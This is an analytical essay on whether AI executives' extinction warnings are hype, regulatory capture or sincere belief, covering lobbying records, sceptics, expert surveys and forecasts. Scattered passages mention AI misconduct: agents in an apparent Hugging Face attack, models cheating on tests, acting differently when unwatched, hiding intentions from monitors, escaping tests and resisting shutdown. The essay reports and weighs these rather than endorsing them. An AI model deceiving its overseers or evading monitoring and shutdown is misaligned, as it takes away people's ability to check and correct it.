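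Zuckerberg seems to have thought that fear of AI was bad for business. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

The comparison has limits. Nvidia earns money when companies train models faster, whichever company wins, and Meta can rely on its large advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on persuading investors that their own models will become extraordinarily powerful, so fear of AI might benefit them even if it benefits no one else. Meta's leaders also no longer all play down the danger, since Alexandr Wang gave a warning in November 2026.

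A fairer test of whether the warnings are meant to attract money is to follow the same leaders over time. Altman said in November 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and he left extinction out of a major essay the following year. In October 2024 Dario Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long and hopeful essay, partly in response to his reputation as a doomer. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised billions of dollars in that period, so their leaders evidently did not think they had to keep frightening people to attract money.

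The gloomier warnings of 2026 came as both companies were considering selling shares to the public. They also followed the attack on Hugging Face and what Amodei described as a drastic acceleration in AI research, so the timing is consistent with both a commercial motive and sincere concern.

Paid advertising for AI tends to avoid fear. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowerment. He also describes AI as deeply unpopular, which makes it risky to frighten customers further. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* observes that the companies want people to trust AI on their phones and computers while warning that it may become dangerous. Someone who wants help with email has little use for an agent that might break into another company's computers. Fear is therefore more likely to persuade investors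 than customers, because investors are buying a share of what AI may become.

The sales argument explains even less about people with no AI to sell. In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) think that spending years on an obscure and unintuitive subject would be an odd way for non-profits and research institutes to seek money. A non-profit can still need donations and attention, but many researchers were working on AI risk when the field offered little of either.

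Some opponents of the industry also distrust the argument. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, say that treating fears about AI as advertising is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. They point to an alliance between large technology companies and the far right, and to governments using AI against people for what they say. A critic who thinks AI is mostly a bubble may miss what powerful people can already do with it.

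### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they govern. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm can gain even from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

Suppose a law makes every AI company pay $20m a year for safety audits. That is $2 per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $100 for one with 200,000. The larger company may earn back more than its $20m if the smaller one has to raise its prices or close.

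Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a political explanation in 1983. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons while giving the bootleggers what they wanted, and the two groups did not have to speak to each other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, comparing people who sincerely feared AI to the Baptists and executives who wanted protection from competition to the bootleggers.

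In Yandle's account, the Baptists can be sincere, and right about alcohol. An AI executive could also be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. The theory is therefore useful for predicting who will support a law, but a poor guide to what any one supporter believes.

### Burry, Eisman, Ng and Sacks

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the collapse of the American housing market in 2008, made several of these accusations at once. After Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, he wrote that such talk was "self-serving". Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026) lists his four points:

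1. Language models are not AI and will not become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up quickly, and a slowdown would help the established companies.
3. Companies need hype to sell shares to the public, and saying that one's product is so good it could be dangerous is hype.
4. A slowdown would hide the fact that the companies' growth is already slowing, as their share sales seem to be slipping.

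Burry's second point, about competition, can be judged by itself. His third and fourth are harder to test together, because by his reasoning the warnings are hype if a company goes ahead with a share sale and cover if it delays one. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its share-sale documents in June, while OpenAI said on 12 September that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. am730's *沽注一擲原型｜Michael Burry質疑AI公司籲控制發展速度 目的為炒作IPO* (2026) quotes his phrase for what the delay would conceal, "uncontrollable slowing growth". The companies' accounts could show whether their growth was slowing, but not that this was why Amodei and Altman spoke.

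Burry is not neutral, because he had long predicted that the AI boom would end badly. By late September he was "more confident than ever before" that he would turn out to be right within a year, according to Financial Express' *Michael Burry says AI has a reasoning problem* (2026). Burry's and Amodei's interests don't refute their arguments.

Steve Eisman, another investor who profited from the 2008 crisis, told CNBC that the AI companies were nervous because they had no moats, meaning lasting advantages that keep competitors out. He said they were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", Asianet Newsable reported. If he is right, the companies should support binding laws, particularly laws that burden their smaller rivals.

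Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team, suggested that the industry was seeking publicity and influence over regulation. He called the September warnings a "wave of PR" that probably had similar purposes to earlier ones. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, which Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI published, lists several other motives. Warning about AI lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals, and lets a politician pose as humanity's protector. It can also create demand for firms that help others comply with new rules. Ng invests in AI start-ups, which generally prefer light regulation, so he has an interest in the outcome too.

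In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies from its main duties. The texts of the bills can largely settle this disagreement.

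### The lobbying record

The companies' positions on important proposals differ more than Eisman's theory would predict:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who escaped its main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Developers of models that cost less than $100m to train |
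| California's SB 53, a law since 2025 | Endorsed it before it became law | Did not endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Companies with annual revenue of $500m or less |
| A proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025 | Opposed the ban | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Every AI company, for the laws it covered |

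Both California bills also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold few companies could reach. SB 1047 would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and undergo yearly audits. The less strict SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

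OpenAI's record fits Eisman's theory badly, because a company that manufactured a crisis to obtain regulation would be unlikely to keep opposing that regulation. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred a single national law to a different one in each state. A more suspicious reading is that it wanted credit for asking for rules without having to obey any. That would support the argument that fear is good publicity but weaken the argument that OpenAI was seeking protection.

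Anthropic comes closer to what Eisman and Sacks describe, because it did support binding laws. But the exemptions in these laws make it hard to say that Anthropic was using them against small start-ups. SB 53 requires Anthropic, but not a small start-up, to publish a full safety policy, which raises Anthropic's costs relative to the start-up's.

The laws could still help Anthropic against companies of its own size. Anthropic had had a public safety policy since 2023, so a duty to publish one added little work, while a large competitor with weaker procedures would have had more to do. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it although it could have applied to his own company, xAI, which makes his support hard to explain as a wish to burden others.

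Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China on grounds of national security. Restricting those sales would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so the policy could serve both purposes. Chip controls fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than SB 53 does, because they mainly burden Chinese developers and Nvidia.

The companies' politics differ too. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. If the leading companies were following one plan to capture regulators, they would be unlikely to fund opposing campaigns.

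Some bills leave more room for capture than others. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injury and property damage. If developers can choose who certifies them, a certifier has a reason to be lenient. Critics worried about capture would do better to look for arrangements like this than to assume that every safety rule protects the leaders.

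### Whom a slowdown would help

The proposals of late 2026 could affect competition more than either California bill, and their effects depend on what they limit. Suppose the leading company's model has a capability score of 100 and a rival's has 80. If a speed limit lets each company gain up to 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead as long as both improve at the maximum rate. Under a ceiling of 110, the leader must stop after gaining 10 points, while the rival can gain 30 and catch up.

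Whether slowing down helps the established companies, as Burry claims, depends on how the slowdown is designed. A common speed limit of the kind Amodei suggested for self-improvement could preserve a leader's advantage. A ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman proposed would tend to remove that advantage, at least until regulators raised it. If only the most advanced companies had to slow down, everyone behind them would gain.

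Amodei's request for an exemption from antitrust law is easier to criticise. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually raise prices and protect themselves from newcomers. Tom's Guide reports that Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission official, opposed letting large AI companies coordinate in ways that would keep cheaper competitors out. An exemption could be narrower than he feared, covering safety tests and delays in training but not prices or customers. Someone outside the companies would have to enforce those limits, because every participant would gain from widening the exemption.

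### Extinction as a distraction

The distraction argument is about the effects of the warnings and could be right whatever their motives. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as two premises and a conclusion. In slightly simpler words:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
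   - technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - politicians concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist later.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from harm that AI does today.
3. Talk of extinction therefore distracts from harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect would be a distraction. They find most of the argument unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

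Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2bn. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. A critic would need evidence that investors put in more money because of the warnings. The critic would also need to show that the extra money draws attention away from present harm, even though some of it could pay for work on that harm.

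Executives are prominent in the debate, but they had power and money before they talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives also dominated discussions of policy, usually by downplaying the dangers. Power and money explain how executives got a hearing, but the warnings may still have brought them more attention. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists treated AI insiders as the natural experts after Coxon resigned and hardly examined their claims. He quotes Bender as saying that critics end up ignored or in a "sceptics box". A researcher could measure the warnings' effect on attention by counting whom journalists quoted before and after them.

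The evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded publicly in 2024 when the company's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. They infer from this that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. That inference is weak, because a company can silence its employees and still choose which dangers its executives talk about.

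Their evidence on politicians is out of date. They relied partly on the veto of SB 1047, but a year later California adopted SB 53, which is largely about catastrophic risks. The fourth effect is therefore more plausible than it was when they wrote. But in the same session California also passed a law on companion chatbots, with safeguards for children, so its legislators could evidently deal with both present and future dangers.

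The second premise depends on attention to one danger reducing attention to another. This is true of some resources, since a legislature has limited time and a foundation can spend each grant only once. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a long-standing complaint that money and talented students go to work on extinction instead of present harm, though others dispute this. Public interest can be different, because someone who starts to worry about AI may become more interested in all its dangers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, but they cite evidence that interest in AI ethics stayed steady or grew as fears of extinction spread. Survey experiments have since found little sign of distraction.

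A more specific form of the argument, that exaggerated dangers can lead lawmakers towards the wrong rules, has better support. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses software that claims to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on emotional manipulation of whole populations, which assumed that the software was very powerful. Campaigners who knew about the harm the software was already doing then redirected the act towards that harm.

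Exaggeration can also cause harm directly, whether or not it draws attention away from other problems. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) blames inflated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it was ready, and for people's willingness to believe its mistakes. But a company can exaggerate in promises as easily as in warnings, and a hospital that buys an unreliable system is more likely to have believed a promise than a warning.

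Seymour wrote that "unfounded" threats divert opposition and regulation from other problems. He had in mind employers who use the prospect of automation to hold down wages, data centres that consume water and energy, and criminals who exploit poorly protected models. The time lawmakers spend on the danger of losing control is entirely wasted only if that danger is imaginary, and the distraction argument cannot establish that it is. If the danger is real, some of that time is well spent, and the remaining disagreement is about how to divide it between this danger and the other problems.

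### From benefit to motive

Bristow and colleagues write that talk of extinction can bring companies publicity, favourable regulation, investment, easier recruitment and fewer questions about copyright and surveillance. They add that academics and campaigners who discuss the same risk may serve corporate interests by accident. If a professor's warning can help a company unintentionally, the benefit cannot show why an executive gave a similar warning.

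Profit can make an executive's warning useless as evidence of sincerity without making it evidence of cynicism. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a chief executive is as likely to be sincere as cynical, and that 80% of sincere executives would warn about AI. If warning were expensive, perhaps only 20% of cynical executives would do it, and a warning would raise the chance that he is sincere from 50% to 80%. If warning is profitable, perhaps 80% of cynical executives would do it too, and the chance would stay at 50%. A warning would suggest cynicism only if cynical executives were more likely to warn than sincere ones.

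Motives can also be mixed. *The Psychology of AI Doom* describes people who begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive praise and attention, and gradually become more alarmist. The rewards have influenced what they say and perhaps what they believe, but these people are not lying. Rewards can also have the opposite effect, because an executive who earns a fortune from AI has good reasons to persuade himself that it is safe.

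The best evidence of a commercial motive would be internal documents in which executives planned their warnings to raise a valuation or burden a competitor, or privately called the danger negligible. The early emails between OpenAI's founders show plenty of rivalry, but also fear of AI. A consistent gap between what a company tells the public and what it tells investors would be weaker but still useful evidence. Anthropic's share-sale documents will allow one such comparison if the company publishes them. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger in such documents, so leaving out a danger the company had warned the public about would be more revealing than including it.

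A company's lobbying can provide similar evidence. It would be reasonable to suspect a company's motives if it supported safety rules only when they hurt its rivals more than itself, and changed its position whenever an amendment reversed that. Support for a rule that burdened the company more than its competitors would be evidence against this suspicion. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only weak evidence of this kind, because the law burdened Anthropic so little.

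## The view that the leaders are sincere but mistaken

A chief executive could warn about AI without hoping to gain anything and still be wrong. Several well-known researchers think the fear of losing control of AI is an honest mistake, but they reject different steps of the argument. Some doubt that today's methods can produce a machine far smarter than people, while others doubt that such a machine could escape human control.

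### Whether language models can get that far

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token could send the answer off course for good. If the chance of that is 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens stays on course about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world by looking at things and handling them. In 2022 he proposed a different design, in which a machine learns to predict what will happen and uses its predictions to plan.

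The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but models that write out their reasoning, run code and check the results can sometimes correct themselves. If a model repaired nine mistakes out of ten, *e* would fall to 0.1%, and the model would finish the 500-token answer correctly about 61% of the time. So LeCun's argument shows why error correction matters, but not that long tasks are impossible. The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, so some systems can already work together on long tasks.

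LeCun's main worry about AI is who will control it. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," he said, according to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state. He worries about this because people will get nearly all their information through AI. Sam Altman says he fears concentrated power too, so he and LeCun disagree less about that than about machines taking over.

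The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that systems trained on examples do well in familiar situations but fail unpredictably in unfamiliar ones, and that more data and computing power will not fix this. He still signed the 2023 pause letter and called for regulation at the Senate hearing where Altman testified. An unreliable machine is less likely to outwit humanity, but it can do great damage if people put it in charge of something important.

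In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that self-improvement in AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. He discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to its own code. Some of these changes make it better at making further changes. Klainerman accepts this result but denies that it demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He is right, because the program's improvements could still dwindle.

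### Safety as engineering

Andrew Ng told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Asianet Newsable reported that he accepted some risks as real, including cyberattacks, and wanted the industry to work on better tests and safeguards.

Engineers have made many dangerous technologies safer using Ng's approach of studying each failure and fixing its cause. This works as long as people survive the first serious failure and recognize it as a failure. The Hugging Face incident met both conditions. If a model hid its intentions, however, its supervisors might not recognize a failure, so Pachocki's report that monitoring is becoming less dependable matters here. Ng's approach could still succeed, but only if the tests improve as quickly as the models.

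Other critics complain that nobody explains how software would kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that people must be able to "prove or disprove" a scientific claim. Scripps News put the question to both sides in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that AI might make new life forms in an automated laboratory.

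Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thought such a project would probably fail. He said that temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right or "the whole thing collapses", and that if they didn't, drug design would be very easy. This is a strong objection to a plan that has to work the first time, but a weaker one if AI can get help from willing people and try again after each failure.

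Research on specific scenarios does not fully support either side. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, the RAND Corporation concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND thought this could change if armed forces used AI in their decisions. It also thought AI might transform the design of synthetic pathogens, though in its scenario people carried out the attack. Jacob Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, because specific scenarios were "very difficult to convey".

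People who fear superintelligence often answer sceptics that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But the beginner can be sure because he knows the champion's record, and superintelligence has no record. When they make this comparison, they are assuming the gap in ability that the sceptics dispute.

### AI as a normal technology

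The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the most developed alternative to the leaders' view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think what matters is power over the world, which intelligence alone does not provide. Before a new method has much effect, it has to become a product, and organisations have to learn to use it, change their routines and satisfy regulators. This took decades with electricity. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it.

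Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and do not give probabilities, which makes their essay hard to compare with the warnings. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI turns out to be a normal technology and a 10% chance that it kills everyone would also give normal technology as the median outcome. Evan Hubinger could therefore accept their central forecast and keep his estimate of more than 10%. To refute him, they have to show that the worst outcomes are very unlikely, for which they rely on their arguments about control.

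*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Larsen's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes those arguments, denying that advanced AI must spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. Hospitals may take ten years to adopt a new system, but such delays would do little to slow AI research, because companies like OpenAI are the first to use the models they build and can start the day they finish them.

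*AI is not normal technology*, by another critic, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but the critic thinks that is the wrong question.

The two groups set out what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and others in which AI research speeds itself up. Both groups expected AI to behave mostly like a normal tool until strong AGI appears. Kapoor and his co-authors also expected that, until at least 2029, AI would keep failing at some routine tasks and remain unsuitable where mistakes are intolerable. A year later, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly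 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### What the worried researchers answer

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI could do terrible harm without a body or a laboratory. He told the BBC that it would be able to cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported. He also expected it to design dangerous computer and biological viruses. Asked about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, he said the estimate did not seem unreasonable to him, but he did not derive it himself.

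David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit working on risks from AI, stresses that people hand power to AI voluntarily. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he pointed out that they increasingly let it make decisions, including "who to kill in a war". Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence is different from power, but Krueger's point partly answers them, because AI does not have to seize power that people give it.

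Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, replied to the sceptics in a 2024 essay, "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously". He argued that companies were racing towards AGI although nobody knew how to make such a system behave as its developers intended. LeCun expects engineers to build safe objectives into future machines, but Bengio does not want to depend on someone discovering how to do this in time. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

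### What building a system teaches

Emily Bender has objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect gives an example from the BBC programme Newsnight, whose presenter answered Hinton's remark about a 10% risk with "Wow. Oh my god." Bender wants reporters to consult many kinds of experts. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was like "asking your AC guy about climate change", according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Delangue later offered to help with Dario Amodei's proposals.

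People who build AI do not necessarily know how armies will use it, whether a pathogen would spread or how governments would react, just as an air-conditioning engineer does not necessarily know what his machines do to the climate. But part of the feared danger comes from how the models themselves behave. People who train models learn how they cheat on tests, how they act when nothing indicates that they are being watched, and how often a fix fails. A biologist or a political scientist would find this hard to learn from outside.

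Staff also see models before the public does. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, the gap between what insiders and their critics know will grow. Samuel Marks observed that senior employees are usually more concerned. Knowing more might be the reason, but perhaps the people who joined early, and are now senior, were the most worried to begin with.

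People who already worry about AI may be more likely to join these companies, which could explain much of the alarm inside them. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, observes that many AI researchers have thought and written about this danger since the mid-2000s, before modern chatbots existed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that doomsday scenarios help the companies recruit "certain types of folks". If 20% of all AI researchers were very worried, and worried researchers were four times as likely as the others to join a particular company, half of that company's researchers would be very worried, even if none had learned anything alarming at work.

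But selection does not explain why people change their minds. Hinton had worked on neural networks for half a century before he became alarmed. Paul Christiano had worried about AI for years, but Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that in September 2026 he wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Something persuaded both men after they had started working on AI, though their new beliefs may be false.

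Forecasting is a separate skill from engineering. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting events in past contests. Hadshar, who described the project with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. In the institute's final report, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If a forecasting record is the best qualification for judging this risk, these figures weaken the case for the warnings.

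However, superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts from spring 2026 of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. People can expect AI to become capable quickly and still think extinction very unlikely, because whether AI causes extinction also depends on how people respond to it.

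People who build AI often misjudge how fast it will advance. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that after a decade in AI she was repeatedly surprised by how rapidly it advanced, however often she updated her predictions. Her predictions kept being too slow, which means she wasn't correcting them enough. Her experience is a reason to doubt the dates insiders predict, but it doesn't support a sceptic who expected even slower progress.

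### Doubters inside the companies

Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The BBC interviewed several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and found some who disagree, according to Mesazhi's Albanian account of the interviews, *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*. Some answered the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because the claims lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths, though few of the worried researchers say this is inevitable.

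Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said the mockery was partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone was so old. Employees had not suddenly come to it the week before, he said. Jain himself had founded an AI safety research company that summer, and he wanted people to prevent specific problems, such as users getting round a model's restrictions.

The BBC's sceptics were few, and most were anonymous. They show that Coxon generalised too far, but not that most of his colleagues disagree with him. Interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, have the opposite bias. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of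 DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

### What surveys of researchers show

Surveys reach many more people, but they ask about different outcomes. The main ones are:

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those reached | The chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, from the 1,321 who got this wording |
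| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers, about a tenth of those contacted | The chance of extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18%, from 1,489 answers |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | For each of 24 risks, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100bn in losses | More than 10% for 18 of the risks |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | The chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than 40% of them gave at least 10% |

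AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. SMARTmania reported the median and mean. The researchers answered long before the Hugging Face incident, so the survey cannot show their reaction to it.

The higher median in 2024 may not reflect a change of opinion. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, and fewer than half got the wording in the table. The published 2024 figure covers 94% of respondents, which suggests that AI Impacts either combined several versions or asked nearly everybody the same one. Either would make the two medians less comparable.

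The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. One of the three versions in 2023 asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. The other two asked about AI causing these outcomes in any way, and about it doing so within a hundred years. Both medians were 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a cause probably helps people imagine it, which makes it seem more likely.

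Rounding exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, rarely 7%. If 51 of 100 people say 5% or less and the other 49 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%.

The effect can be even larger for dates. Korzekwa and others report that the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, yet the answers are 69 years apart.

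Worried people might also be more likely to take part in a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Before the talks at a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5%. To guard against this effect in 2023, AI Impacts paid respondents and did not mention risk in the invitation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%. Activists therefore did not produce the result. But if people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may mean little more than "unlikely, but not impossible".

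AI Impacts argues that these guesses disprove the belief that nobody in the field is worried, and they do. It does not claim that they are reliable forecasts, and the survey's designers warned that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported. Advocates are less careful. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it", but the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

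The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which experts revised their ratings over three rounds, is easy to misread in the same way because it counts a loss of $100bn as catastrophic even if nobody dies, a definition that would include the botnet Amodei fears.

The Cybernews survey is the most recent and the smallest, with 103 answers, so a result near 50% could easily be off by 10 percentage points even if the researchers who answered were a random sample. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental discovery, as LeCun does, but 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful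 models and another 16% wanted a temporary pause. Deliberate misuse was the most common choice for the main danger of the next ten years, at 38%.

Experts also disagree widely among themselves, and a median does not show this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

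### What would change their minds

Most of the dispute depends on four questions of fact: whether gains in AI research compound, whether AI keeps getting more reliable, whether intelligence leads to power, and whether people can keep checking what AI does.

The best recent evidence on compounding comes from four researchers at the evaluator METR, who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, Mother Jones reported. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may improve faster than performance on less clearly defined tasks. A single doubling is compatible with both Klainerman's doubts and the worried researchers' expectation of a runaway. Klainerman would have much less reason for doubt if the next two generations of models raised the speed-up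 to four times and then eight, while the worried researchers should consider a runaway less likely if the speed-up stayed at two.

Reliability is easier to observe. Marcus and LeCun would have to reconsider if language models ran long projects in unfamiliar settings for months without serious errors or people having to step in. If the models kept failing at routine work into the 2030s despite far more computing power, the leaders' forecasts would look much less credible.

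A sceptic of AI's power, such as Xing, should worry if AI guided untrained people through difficult laboratory work they had previously failed at. Worried researchers should be reassured if increasingly capable agents kept escaping from tests but ordinary defences stopped them easily. Blind trials could show how well people can check AI. Researchers could train some models to hide a harmful goal, mix them with normal ones and ask supervisors to identify the altered ones. Consistent success with the most capable models would support Ng, and a falling success rate would support Pachocki.

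Such evidence may not persuade people quickly. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks discussing their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Both groups thought it would matter if independent evaluators found, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But neither group expected any single finding by then to close much of the gap.

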